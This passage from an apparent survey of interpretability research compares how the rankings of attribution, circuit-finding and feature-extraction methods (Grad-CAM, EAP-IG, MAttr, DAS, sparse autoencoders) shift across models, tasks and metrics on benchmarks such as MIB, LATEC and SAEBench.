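Changing the metric reordered the methods more than changing the architecture did. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM was the best method on insertion and the worst on deletion. If insertion is what matters, choosing Grad-CAM for CLIP because it ranked first on ResNet-50 gives a score 0.013 below that of the best method on CLIP, which scores 0.397.

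The overall ranking is less stable than the ranking by insertion score, partly because it averages metrics that disagree, some of which are doubtful. Two of the six metrics have identical values in all the published ImageNet results, so the average counts the same information twice. On two of the medical datasets, ResNet-50 assigned practically every image to one class, and all 11 methods tied on those same two metrics. The average ranks for ImageNet also differ between two of the study's tables. For example, Grad-CAM on ResNet-50 has an average rank of 2.67 in one and 4.50 in the other.

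Klein and colleagues tested whether metrics agreed on each method's rank more closely than random rankings would. The faithfulness metrics did so for Expected Gradients in every image cell, but for Occlusion in none. Occlusion, which covers one patch at a time and measures the drop in the model's confidence, ranked anywhere from 2nd to 16th out of 17 depending on the faithfulness metric. It ranked 3rd on a metric that also removes whole regions, but 16th on one that changes pixels in small steps. Klein and colleagues conclude that metrics tend to favor methods that work the way they do.

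In *DocXEval*, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) compared 13 methods on models that read scanned documents, using four models, eight datasets and 17 metrics. Occlusion was the most faithful method overall. To treat all methods equally, they added up each method's scores within each word or image patch before evaluation. The evaluation therefore used the same kind of unit that Occlusion removes, which may also have helped Occlusion here. They found moderate to strong agreement among several of the faithfulness metrics but judged two metrics unreliable, including infidelity, one of the six that Kowsar and colleagues averaged.

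### Other kinds of data

A change in the kind of data can reverse a ranking. In LATEC, LIME had the worst average faithfulness rank on images and the best on point clouds, which have far fewer inputs to mask. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM's average rank was 2.67 on ImageNet but 7.78 on CT scans, and the best method differed between most of the medical fields. Rankings were steadier on ViT-Base, where Grad-CAM ranked first on four of the six kinds of image. The medical tests used separately trained versions of each model, so the model weights changed along with the images.

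In genomics, *Position* compared five methods on three models that predict where proteins called transcription factors bind to DNA. Agreement was low, with an average correlation of at most 0.37 between any two methods' scores. Integrated gradients usually did best in the deletion tests on one of the models, but no method was consistently best. For two of the five proteins, deleting the top-ranked positions hardly affected that model's confidence, whichever method had ranked them. No method worked for these proteins, so the choice between them mattered little. Despite the low agreement between methods, 86% of the 3,575 genomics papers the study surveyed relied on a single one.

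### From pixels to components

The deletion protocols correspond closely to tests of circuits. Deleting the lowest-scoring pixels first (LeRF) is like testing a circuit's faithfulness, and deleting the highest-scoring pixels first (MoRF) is like knocking the circuit out. The area under the curve is like an average over circuit sizes. In Meta-Rank, no pair of MoRF and LeRF rankings agreed strongly. The language-model results for MAttr and JuntaLearner similarly differed depending on whether the test measured preserving a behavior or removing it.

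Occlusion resembles exact patching because both change one part at a time. Input×Gradient is attribution patching applied to pixels, with a blank image as the altered input. In LATEC, integrated gradients ranked higher than Input×Gradient on faithfulness for images and volumes, with both CNNs and transformers. On point clouds, the two methods tied for CNNs, and Input×Gradient ranked higher for transformers. Input×Gradient also ranked slightly higher in Meta-Rank. These results fit the expectation that integrated gradients will usually rank higher, but by a small enough margin that the order can reverse.

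*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applies the same statistics, without adaptation, to sparse autoencoder features in a language model, correlating each feature's score with the measured effect of removing or amplifying it. According to the paper, a correlation near 0 across 20 features could reflect either no relationship or a moderate one, and testing only the features one method ranks highest lowers that method's own correlation because its scores then vary less. *EEG-Xplain* (2026), a framework for models of brain recordings, does not rely on a stable ranking. When methods disagree, it uses faithfulness scores to choose one for each pairing of model and task.

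The size of the correlations is less likely to carry over to circuit-finding methods, which score model components instead of pixels. Every model in a comparison can receive the same pixels, but an attention head in GPT-2 small has no obvious counterpart in Llama-3.1 8B. Deleting pixels also produces unnatural images, whereas patching inserts activations from another ordinary input, though the resulting mixture can be unusual too. Grad-CAM, which accounts for some of the largest shifts in the vision results, depends on the spatial layout of an image and has no close equivalent among circuit-finding methods.

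## Leaderboards for circuit-finding methods across four language models

In MIB's circuit track, Mueller and colleagues score circuit-finding methods on four language models under the same rules. Meta-Rank and LATEC make similar comparisons of interpretability methods for image classifiers. MIB's public leaderboard accepts new methods, and a separate track compares featurizers.

### Models, tasks and cells

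The models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. Besides IOI, the benchmark has three tasks. In Arithmetic, the model adds or subtracts two numbers of up to two digits each. In multiple-choice question answering (MCQA), the prompt gives an object's color and the model picks that color from four lettered options, so it needs no outside knowledge. ARC has grade-school science questions in the same format, divided into an Easy and a Challenge set.

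The altered inputs depend on the task. For IOI, a third name replaces the second mention of the repeated name. Arithmetic uses different random numbers, and the multiple-choice tasks change the order or the labels of the options.

Mueller and colleagues include only models that can do the task, so GPT-2 appears only on IOI. They test only Llama on arithmetic, because Qwen and Gemma split numbers into separate digits and most of their answers would take more than one token. If addition and subtraction count as one task, there are eleven model-task pairs: four for IOI, three for MCQA, two for ARC Easy, and one each for arithmetic and ARC Challenge. Llama is the only model tested on all five tasks. IOI is the only task on which all four models can be compared, and comparing GPT-2's IOI results with results on any other task also means changing the model.

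Each task has a public test set for developing methods and a private one for the leaderboard. The IOI test sets have 1,000 sentences each, and the private one uses names and objects that don't appear in the public data. The MCQA test sets have only 50 questions each.

### How CPR and CMD are computed

A method that scores connections produces a whole series of circuits, because a researcher can keep any share of the top-scoring ones. Let f(k) be the faithfulness of the circuit that keeps a share k of the model's connections. The two summary scores are

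CPR = ∫₀¹ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk

CPR (circuit performance ratio) is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. CMD (circuit-model distance) is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better. A circuit that favors the right answer more strongly than the full model raises CPR but worsens CMD. Mueller and colleagues recommend CPR for finding the components that support a behavior, and CMD for explaining everything the model does on the task, including the parts that work against the right answer.

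The benchmark measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes (0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of connections) and joins the points with straight lines. Because circuit size is on a linear scale, large circuits dominate the result. The circuit with half of all connections gets 40% of the weight, the one with a fifth gets 20%, and the six circuits with 5% or fewer get about 7% together.

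Suppose one method's circuits have a faithfulness of 0 up to a size of 10%, then 2 at 20%, 1.2 at 50% and 1 for the full model. Its CPR is 0.2 × 2 + 0.4 × 1.2 + 0.25 × 1 = 1.13, and its CMD is 0.43. Another method's circuits reach a faithfulness of 1 at a size of 1% and stay there, which gives a CPR of 0.99 and a CMD of 0.01. CPR ranks the first method higher, although its small circuits are useless.

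A random ordering has a CPR of about 0.25. Arora and colleagues point out that this is only because faithfulness has to rise from about 0 to 1 between the last two circuit sizes. CPR also has no upper limit, so a single cell can dominate an average. To prevent this, the leaderboard also shows a score that maps each value to the range from 0 to 1 before averaging.

Some methods score nodes instead of connections. The benchmark counts a node as all of its outgoing connections, and a single neuron as the corresponding fraction of them. This rule puts node-level circuits at a disadvantage because each node uses up a lot of the size limit.

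Mueller and colleagues also compute CPR and CMD on different circuits from the same method. For CPR, they keep the connections with the highest scores, and for CMD, those whose scores have the highest absolute values, which brings in connections that hurt performance. One method has a CPR of 3.20 and a CMD of 0.04 for Gemma on IOI, which is possible only because the circuits differ. If they were the same, CMD could not be smaller than the distance between CPR and 1, which is 2.20 here.

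### How stable the ranking is

Mueller and colleagues found that EAP-IG-inputs, the version of edge attribution patching that mixes the two inputs' embeddings, performed best on average by both scores. They judged several other methods competitive, including EAP-IG-activations, the slower version that mixes activations.

BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, ran a competition on the benchmark in 2025. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) includes CPR scores for six attribution patching methods in all eleven cells. The six are the two EAP-IG versions, plain EAP, a version of EAP that uses average activations instead of the altered input's, and two methods that score individual neurons (NAP and NAP-IG). The last column gives the rank correlation between each cell's scores and those for GPT-2 on IOI.

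| Cell | EAP-IG-inputs | EAP-IG-activations | EAP | EAP (mean) | NAP-IG | NAP | Rho with GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 | 1.85 | 1.82 | 1.20 | 0.29 | 0.76 | 0.28 | |
| IOI, Qwen | 1.63 | 1.63 | 0.26 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| IOI, Gemma | 3.20 | 2.07 | 1.29 | 0.68 | 1.52 | 0.30 | 0.94 |
| IOI, Llama | 2.08 | 1.60 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| Arithmetic, Llama | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.27 | 1.00 |
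| MCQA, Qwen | 1.16 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.84 |
| MCQA, Gemma | 1.64 | 1.57 | 1.49 | 0.33 | 1.71 | 1.47 | 0.60 |
| MCQA, Llama | 1.05 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 1.87 | 1.69 | −0.14 |
| ARC Easy, Gemma | 1.53 | 1.70 | 1.08 | 0.26 | 1.53 | 1.01 | 0.75 |
| ARC Easy, Llama | 1.04 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.84 |
| ARC Challenge, Llama | 0.98 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.67 |

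The scores are identical to those in the appendix of Mueller and colleagues' paper, but that paper lists them as public test results and the competition paper labels them private. Neither paper reports rank correlations. The correlations, concordance and regret in this section are new calculations from the published scores.

EAP-IG-inputs is first or tied for first in eight of the eleven cells. The ranking of methods on GPT-2 is also a fair guide to their ranking in most other cells, with an average correlation of 0.68. On IOI, the rankings for GPT-2 and Llama have a correlation of 0.83, despite the large difference in model size. But on Llama, the rankings for IOI and MCQA have a correlation of −0.54, and the two neuron-level methods are last on IOI and first on MCQA.

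Kendall's W for the eleven cells is 0.52, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.47 between pairs of cells. Unrelated rankings would give a W of about 0.09, so the rankings clearly agree to some extent. Much of the agreement is about the winner, EAP-IG-inputs. Removing it lowers W to 0.38 for the other five methods.

Rankings correlate more strongly between models than between tasks only when MCQA on Llama is included. Across all eleven cells, the average correlation is 0.61 for the ten pairs that share a task and 0.41 for the fourteen pairs that share a model. Without MCQA on Llama, these averages are 0.66 and 0.73, and W for the remaining ten cells is 0.64.

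These numbers are imprecise. With six methods, a correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so even the 0.83 between GPT-2 and Llama is not significant. Some correlations also depend on which methods are included. Mueller and colleagues scored information flow routes in every cell too, a method that compares the vectors that components write and read, without any patching. Adding it leaves W almost unchanged at 0.53, but moves the correlation between IOI and MCQA on Llama from −0.54 to −0.11.

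Results on the private test are similar. EAP-IG-inputs is again first or tied for first in eight cells, and the correlation between IOI and MCQA on Llama is −0.71. W is lower, at 0.38, but a misprint may account for part of the drop. Mueller and colleagues list a private CPR of 1.61 for EAP-IG-inputs on MCQA with Qwen, but *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (Mondorf, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives 1.15. Mueller and colleagues' private values for Qwen and Gemma closely match the public values for Gemma and Llama, as if they had been printed one column too far to the left. If Gemma's true value is 1.61, W is 0.44.

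### What a wrong choice costs

EAP-IG-inputs scores highest of these six methods on GPT-2, so someone who chooses a method by its GPT-2 results would use it for every model and task. In eight model-task pairs, none of the other five scores higher. It scores 0.07 below the best method on MCQA with Gemma and 0.17 below on ARC Easy with Gemma. On MCQA with Llama, it scores 1.05, which is 0.82 below NAP-IG's 1.87. A random ordering scores 0.26 there, so EAP-IG-inputs achieves about half of the best method's improvement over chance.

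Trying a second method would not have helped much, because NAP-IG ranks fourth of the six methods on GPT-2 and a researcher would have to carry over the top four to include it. The loss is unlikely to be due to the particular 50 test questions used, because NAP-IG scores 1.84 on the private set.

The largest reversal in the table may depend more on the unit of analysis than on how effects are estimated. NAP-IG works on individual neurons in Mueller and colleagues' tests. When Arora and colleagues applied integrated gradients to whole attention heads and MLP layers, with the same number of points, the CPR on the validation questions for this cell was 1.03, compared with 1.06 for their rerun of EAP-IG-inputs.

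The reversal also depends on using CPR as the metric. On MCQA with Llama, the six methods' CPR and CMD rankings have a correlation of −0.6. NAP-IG and NAP are the two best methods on CPR but the two worst on CMD, where they score 0.33 and 0.32, compared with 0.09 for plain EAP (lower is better). The top method on CPR is therefore a poor choice for a researcher who wants circuits that behave like the full model.

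CMD rankings look much more stable overall, with a W of 0.83 across the eleven cells, mostly because the neuron-level methods are nearly always last and EAP with average activations is usually fourth. For the three leading methods (plain EAP and the two EAP-IG versions), W is 0.03, no better than chance. Their scores are often within 0.01 of one another, so the order rarely matters. An exception is ARC on Llama, where EAP-IG-activations does worse than plain EAP by 0.19 on both the Easy and the Challenge set, although the two tie on GPT-2.

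### Methods that win on GPT-2 and fail on Qwen

Some of the strongest methods on GPT-2 are not among the six above because they lack scores in some cells. Two of these excluded methods do far worse on Qwen than on GPT-2 on the same task, IOI.

| Method | CMD, GPT-2 | CMD, Qwen | CPR, GPT-2 | CPR, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 2.30 | 1.21 |
| Isolating Path Effects (IPE) | 0.02 | 0.57 | 2.24 | 0.35 |
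| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 1.85 | 1.63 |
| Uniform Gradient Sampling (UGS) | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

Exact edge patching had the best scores on GPT-2 in Mueller and colleagues' original comparison. On Qwen, its CMD was worse than every other method's except information flow routes and the random baseline. Choosing it for its CMD on GPT-2 would lose 0.48 on Qwen, while choosing EAP-IG-inputs, which was only 0.01 behind on GPT-2, would lose 0.01.

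Mueller and colleagues suggest that using fewer examples and scoring each connection separately may explain the poor result. Separate scoring cannot be the full explanation, since plain EAP approximates the same effects and has a CMD of 0.15 on Qwen. UGS, the mask method in the table, considers many connections together and does well on CMD for IOI with both models. But on MCQA with Qwen, it has a CMD of 0.20, compared with 0.08 for EAP-IG-inputs.

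IPE, a competition entry by Brunello and colleagues, scores entire paths from the input to the output. It is designed to avoid disturbing other paths that share some of the same connections, as other patching methods that target a path do. Arad and colleagues note its good results on GPT-2 but do not explain the drop on Qwen. One possible reason is that Qwen has 24 layers and GPT-2 has 12. The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so a search of fixed length covers a much smaller share of them in Qwen.

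Exact edge patching and UGS have results in only three of the eleven cells, all on the two smallest models, because of the limits on running time and memory. The same is true of EAP with "optimal ablations", which replaces activations with a vector trained to do as little damage as possible. An average over only the cells where a method ran can therefore hide poor performance on large models. Users can restrict the leaderboard to chosen models and tasks, and it then recalculates the averages, which makes a fair comparison possible.

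### Filling the empty cells

Arora and colleagues ran exact patching in all the cells by applying it to whole components instead of connections. They also ran several gradient methods, including RelP, which changes how gradients pass through some parts of the network. The table shows the methods' validation CPR on IOI.

| Node-level method | GPT-2 | Qwen | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching (noising) | 1.55 | 1.13 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
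| Integrated gradients, 5 points | 1.29 | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.39 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 points | 1.54 | 1.37 | 1.59 | 1.52 |
| RelP | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 1.11 |
| MAttr | 1.83 | 1.57 | 1.81 | 2.22 |

Exact patching gets steadily worse as models get larger. On GPT-2 it does as well as integrated gradients with ten points, but on Llama it is 1.10 behind and not far above chance. This would be expected if components interact more strongly in larger models, as the comparisons of noising and denoising in GPT-2 medium and GPT-2 XL suggested.

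Sample size is a competing explanation. GPT-2 has 157 components at this level and Llama has 1,057, but exact patching used between 63,000 and 144,000 passes per task for all models. If each pass patches one component on one prompt, Llama's components had at most about 140 prompts each, while GPT-2's had at least 400. But on addition with Llama, where too few prompts would probably have hurt too, exact patching scored 1.21, almost the same as integrated gradients with ten points (1.22).

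One setting, the number of points used for integrated gradients, can produce an apparent reversal in the rankings. With five points, the method beats RelP easily on GPT-2 but loses to it on Llama. With ten, it wins on all four models. Going from five to ten points raises its average CPR across all tasks from 0.82 to 1.30, and going to thirty adds nothing. Connection-level scores hardly change, averaging 1.56 with five points and 1.61 with ten. Five points was the benchmark's standard, so a researcher who kept this setting for nodes could easily have concluded that integrated gradients does not work on Llama.

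RelP looks better on CMD. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tested it with Llama on five of the benchmark's tasks, and it had the best CMD on three and the second best on the other two. Testing only Llama would not have shown that RelP's CPR on IOI is at chance level with GPT-2 and Qwen.

### Competition entries

Three teams entered the competition's circuit track. Mondorf and colleagues combined existing methods, reasoning that each is biased toward different components. Their "parallel" ensemble averages the scores from plain EAP and the two EAP-IG versions. Their "sequential" ensemble starts edge pruning, a mask method, from the EAP-IG-inputs scores and trains for 1,000 steps. A hybrid averages all four sets of scores. The table gives CPR on the private test.

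| Method | IOI, GPT-2 | IOI, Qwen | MCQA, Qwen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-inputs | 1.89 | 1.73 | 1.15 | 1.59 |
| Parallel ensemble | 2.11 | 1.88 | 0.79 | 1.59 |
| Sequential ensemble | 2.37 | 1.71 | 1.16 | 1.75 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 | 1.83 |

The two simpler ensembles swap places between IOI and MCQA on the same model, but the hybrid is first or tied in every cell, so averaging is a reasonable way to protect against an unstable ranking. It is less clear how far the result extends, because the team entered only the three required cells, all on small models, and tuned learning rates and sparsity targets separately for each cell. The hybrid's average CMD was also no better than EAP-IG-inputs'.

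Nikankin and colleagues kept the scores from EAP-IG but changed how they built a circuit from them. They noticed that the same connection can help on some examples and hurt on others, so they recalculated the scores on many resamples of the training data and dropped connections whose scores had inconsistent signs. They also reserved a fixed share of the circuit for connections with positive scores and replaced the usual greedy selection with an optimization over the whole circuit.

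This entry covers nine cells. In eight of them, its CMD is at most 0.08, about as good as the best baselines. The exception is MCQA with Llama, where the baseline ranking also does not hold. The entry's CMD there is 0.45, compared with 0.14 for unmodified EAP-IG-inputs, and its CPR is 1.22, better than EAP-IG-inputs but well below NAP-IG.

### The leaderboard in 2026

According to Arora and colleagues, in September 2026 the connection-level version of MAttr averaged a CPR of 5.6 on the leaderboard's private test, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. This version led in every cell, by 46% to 343%.

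MAttr's lead over older methods is just as consistent on the validation data, where it beats EAP-IG-inputs and edge pruning in all twelve cells (counting addition and subtraction separately). The order of the other two depends on the model. Edge pruning beats EAP-IG-inputs in the nine cells for the other models, often by a wide margin, but loses in all three Gemma cells. On IOI, edge pruning scores 3.17 against 2.02 for EAP-IG-inputs with GPT-2, but 1.24 against 3.12 with Gemma. A researcher who chose edge pruning for its GPT-2 result on IOI would therefore score 1.88 lower on Gemma than with EAP-IG-inputs.

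Arora and colleagues' node-level results allow a test of stability across more varied methods than the six in the competition table. The seven compared here are MAttr, two older mask methods (DBM and node pruning), exact patching by noising, integrated gradients with ten points, and two other gradient methods (AttnLRP and GIM). Kendall's W for their CPR rankings over the twelve cells is 0.55. MAttr is first in every cell, and without it W falls to 0.27. DBM is usually second, and removing it as well lowers W to 0.07, about what unrelated rankings would give. A large lead can therefore be very stable even when the order of the remaining methods is close to random. Many of the remaining methods have nearly equal scores, so part of the reshuffling is noise.

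Retraining MAttr with three random seeds gives some indication of the noise. The standard deviation of its node-level CPR was 0.01 on IOI with GPT-2, 0.11 on MCQA with Llama and 0.43 on ARC Challenge with Llama. The benchmark's tables have no error bars, and a difference of 0.1 on a multiple-choice task with Llama could mean much less than the same difference on GPT-2. Methods that do not involve training may vary less.

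MAttr leads only on CPR. On IOI with GPT-2, its connection-level circuits have a CPR of 10.59, so on average they recover more than ten times the full model's preference for the right name. Such circuits are useful for finding what drives a behavior, but they do not behave like the full model.

Arora and colleagues introduced another measure, compactness, partly to address this. It measures how often a circuit scores the right answer above the wrong one, regardless of the margin, and gives more weight to small circuits by averaging over size on a logarithmic scale. EAP-IG-inputs has higher compactness than MAttr in ten of the twelve cells, averaging 0.93 against 0.83. Training MAttr more often on small circuits raises its average compactness to 0.92 and lowers its CPR only slightly, from 6.59 to 6.29. Edge pruning, which beats EAP-IG-inputs on CPR in most cells, has an average compactness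 of only about 0.56.

### A method that accounts for interactions

*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan et al., October 2026) compared JuntaLearner, which learns from sets of components, with other methods on GPT-2 Small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1 8B. The five tasks were IOI, subject-verb agreement, addition, repeating a sequence, and tracking which object is in which box. All methods ranked only attention heads.

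They added two tests to faithfulness. "Kill" measures how much of the behavior disappears when the circuit is patched. "Net" subtracts the average damage that the same patch does to the other tasks, so a circuit made of general-purpose heads scores badly. They averaged each test's scores over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale and capped values at 1, so a circuit gets no credit for exceeding the full model. The table shows the averages for all fifteen cells. "Signed" methods rank heads by their score rather than by its absolute value.

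| Method | Kill | Faithfulness | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Exact patching, signed | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| EAP, signed | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| MAttr | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| EAP-IG, signed | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 |

Plain EAP beats EAP-IG on all three tests, the opposite of MIB's result. When heads are ranked by absolute value, EAP-IG is slightly ahead on kill and faithfulness but still behind on net. This is a significant exception because integrated gradients was supposed to be the safer choice. The models, tasks, units and summary score all differ from MIB's, and the comparison does not show which of these differences is responsible.

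JuntaLearner, signed exact patching and signed EAP were also hard to tell apart on GPT-2, where they scored within a few hundredths of each other on almost every task. On Llama, however, JuntaLearner did better than every other method on each of the three tests, averaged over the tasks.

The comparison favors JuntaLearner somewhat. Vaidyanathan and colleagues trained 572 configurations in total and chose JuntaLearner's setting for each model by its median score across the same five tasks, whereas MAttr used its published settings. Their test on MIB is fairer to MAttr because they ran JuntaLearner only once per cell, without tuning.

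On MIB's public test set, MAttr's published circuits had higher CPR than JuntaLearner's, mostly because they exceeded the full model's performance. JuntaLearner did much better on CMD, where lower is better, averaging about 0.24 over the twelve cells compared with about 0.92 for MAttr. It also did better on kill and net. But MAttr still scored better on faithfulness when the summary used a logarithmic scale and a cap, because its circuits reached high faithfulness at smaller sizes.

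## Comparing neurons, sparse autoencoders and trained directions across models

Circuit-finding methods choose among whole components, but a single component's output can encode several concepts. MIB's other track ranks featurizers, which try to separate those concepts. Distributed alignment search (DAS) scores highest on nearly every model and task when scores are averaged over layers. The ranking of the other methods is less consistent, and that of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) depends heavily on the test.

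### How featurizers work

The simplest units are the individual numbers in an activation. Mueller and colleagues call them neurons, but that word more often means the hidden units inside an MLP layer, so "dimensions" is clearer. Principal component analysis (PCA) replaces the dimensions with the directions along which activations vary most.

An SAE learns a much larger set of directions. In its basic form it computes

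h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D h + b_D

where x is the activation, x̂ is its reconstruction and h lists the strengths of the features. ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training adjusts the weights W and b to minimize

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|hᵢ|

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second pushes most feature strengths to zero.

DAS instead starts from one variable of a hypothesized algorithm. It trains a set of perpendicular directions so that changing the activation along them has the same effect on the output as changing the variable.

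Dimensions, principal components and SAE features aren't linked to a variable in this way, so Mueller and colleagues train a mask to select the most suitable ones. These methods therefore use the hypothesized algorithm too, but only to choose among existing units, whereas DAS also uses it to build new ones. The baseline is the full vector.

### Testing features by swapping them

Suppose we hypothesize that a model adds two-digit numbers by carrying the one. In 17 + 25, the last digits add up to 12, so the carry is 1 and the answer is 42. In 30 + 47, the carry is 0. If the carry in the first sum were 0 instead of 1, the algorithm would give 32.

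To test a set of features, the experimenter runs the model on 17 + 25 but overwrites those features with their values from 30 + 47. An answer of 32 is evidence that the features hold the carry. If the answer is still 42, the swap had no effect, and if it is 77, the swap copied the whole sum. The score is the share of such pairs on which the model gives the same answer as the algorithm. Mueller and colleagues use only prompts that the model answers correctly without any swap.

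With x as the activation on the original input and x′ as the one on the other input, most of these swaps have the form

new activation = x + P(x′ − x)

For the full vector, P leaves the difference unchanged, so the result is x′. For masked dimensions, P keeps the selected numbers and sets the others to zero. For PCA and DAS, it keeps only the part of the difference that lies along the chosen directions. For an SAE, the change is instead W_D applied to the difference in the selected features' strengths, and the part that the SAE did not reconstruct stays the same.

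DAS can choose any set of perpendicular directions, including single dimensions and principal components. It should therefore do at least as well as either if its training succeeds and it has enough directions.

### The ranking on MIB

For multiple-choice questions, the hypothesized algorithm finds the position of the right option and then looks up its letter, so there are two variables to search for. Another task, RAVEL, uses questions about cities. In this task, a swap should, for example, change a city's continent without changing its country or language.

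The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. It covers nine of the 18 combinations of model, task and variable that have accuracy scores.

| Variable and model | DAS | Masked dimensions | PCA | SAE | Full vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer letter, ARC Easy, Gemma | 88 (94) | 82 (99) | 78 (98) | 70 (89) | 63 (100) |
| Answer letter, ARC Easy, Llama | 88 (99) | 85 (100) | 84 (100) | 74 (94) | 68 (100) |
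| Answer position, ARC Easy, Gemma | 76 (88) | 63 (80) | 64 (81) | 54 (70) | 43 (74) |
| Answer position, ARC Easy, Llama | 74 (84) | 69 (82) | 72 (83) | 55 (67) | 47 (72) |
| Answer letter, MCQA, Qwen | 86 (95) | 46 (94) | 22 (76) | – | 35 (99) |
| Continent, RAVEL, Gemma | 75 (85) | 66 (71) | 63 (70) | 64 (72) | 48 (62) |
| Continent, RAVEL, Llama | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 62 (74) | 64 (72) | 53 (62) |
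| Carry, addition, Gemma | 31 (35) | 33 (43) | 32 (44) | 32 (44) | 29 (35) |
| Carry, addition, Llama | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 37 (56) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |

DAS has the highest layer average in 17 of the 18 combinations. It also has the smallest error on IOI, where Mueller and colleagues tested only the four S-inhibition heads of GPT-2. The margin is tiny for the position of the repeated name (2.20 against 2.22 for masked dimensions) and larger for the name itself (2.08 against 2.33 for PCA).

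Averaged across layers, SAE features score lower than masked dimensions in all 16 combinations that include both, by a mean of about 7 points. When each method is judged by its best layer, SAE features lead in three of the 16, each time by one point. The SAEs came from two public collections, Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, so the result may not hold for other SAEs.

The five methods rank in nearly the same order on Gemma and Llama. Rankings calculated from the published layer averages have a mean correlation of 0.89 across eight variables, or 0.96 without the carry variable. Part of this agreement follows from how two of the methods work, because DAS is trained on the score used to rank the methods, and the full vector cannot separate one variable from another.

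Whether SAEs or PCA scores higher depends more on the task than on the model. PCA leads by 8 to 17 points on all four ARC variables, while SAEs lead by 1 to 3 points on all six RAVEL variables. PCA also does badly on most of MCQA, and Mueller and colleagues suspect that the roughly 100 training examples for that task were too few to find good components.

### The best layer instead of the average

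A researcher with labeled prompts can try every layer and keep the best one. When each method is scored at its best layer, DAS is first or tied for first in 13 of the 18 combinations. Four of the five exceptions involve the answer-letter variable. On Gemma, the full vector reaches 100% for this variable on both multiple-choice tasks and masked dimensions reach 99% on both, compared with 94% and 97% for DAS.

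The full vector gets a perfect score because, late in the network, the activation at the last token already determines the answer. Copying all of it copies the other prompt's answer without isolating anything. When a swap has to change one fact and leave others alone, the full vector does much worse, scoring 62% in its best layer for continents on Gemma, compared with 85% for DAS.

Best-layer rankings also agree less between Gemma and Llama, with a mean correlation of 0.70 over the same eight variables. Still, someone who always chose DAS would lose at most 6 points by best layer compared with the best method, except on Gemma's carry variable, where they would lose 9. Always choosing masked dimensions would lose up to 18 points by best layer and up to 40 by layer average.

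### The carry variable on Gemma and Llama

DAS has the highest layer average in every case except Gemma's carry variable, where it comes fourth of five. But all five averages there lie between 29% and 33%, which Mueller and colleagues describe as chance level. On Llama, DAS leads masked dimensions by 7 points, and they consider even that only a faint sign of success.

They attribute the difference between the models to tokenization. Gemma splits numbers into digits and Llama does not, so the two may add in different ways. It is also possible that neither model has a carry variable, or that the models store it in a form that no set of directions can capture.

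Under any of these explanations, the change in rank is weak evidence about DAS. If Gemma has no such variable, there is nothing for any method to detect, and the order of their scores is mostly noise. A benchmark that includes such a case will make its ranking look less stable than it is.

### SAE designs on a larger and a smaller model

MIB treats the SAE as one method, but SAEs come in many designs. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on the same data and scored them on eight metrics. The SAEs had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 features and took their input from a middle layer of either Gemma-2-2B or Pythia-160M.

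Most of the designs differ in how they keep the number of active features low. The basic ReLU design uses the penalty λ. TopK keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for each token, and BatchTopK lets that number vary between tokens. JumpReLU switches off any feature below a learned threshold. Gated and P-annealing SAEs are other variants. The Matryoshka design nests small dictionaries inside larger ones and requires each to reconstruct the activation by itself, so the first features must cover broad concepts and later ones add detail.

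Researchers traditionally evaluate an SAE by replacing the original activation with the SAE's reconstruction and measuring how well the model still predicts text.

Feature absorption happens when one concept implies another. Everything red has a color, so an SAE with a "red" feature can learn "has a color, except red" instead of a general color feature. This makes the representation sparser but harder to interpret. In a typical case, a feature for words that start with S activates on 95% of them but not on the rest, for no obvious reason.

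Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier that has learned to rely on the wrong cue, such as gender when it should identify a person's profession. Karvonen and colleagues switch off the 20 or so features most closely tied to gender and measure how much better the classifier identifies professions. It improves most if a few features hold all the information about gender and little else.

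On Gemma, Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight metrics at the usual sparsity of 40 to 200 active features per token: absorption, spurious correlation removal, the RAVEL city test, a similar test with several classes, and detecting a concept from a single feature. They led by 30% to 40% on the first two. But on reconstruction, the traditional measure, they ranked only fifth of seven with fewer than 100 active features, behind BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU and Gated.

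The ranking also depends on sparsity. Above 200 active features, Matryoshka often lost its lead, and the basic ReLU design had the best single-feature detection, although it was worse than the others on most metrics.

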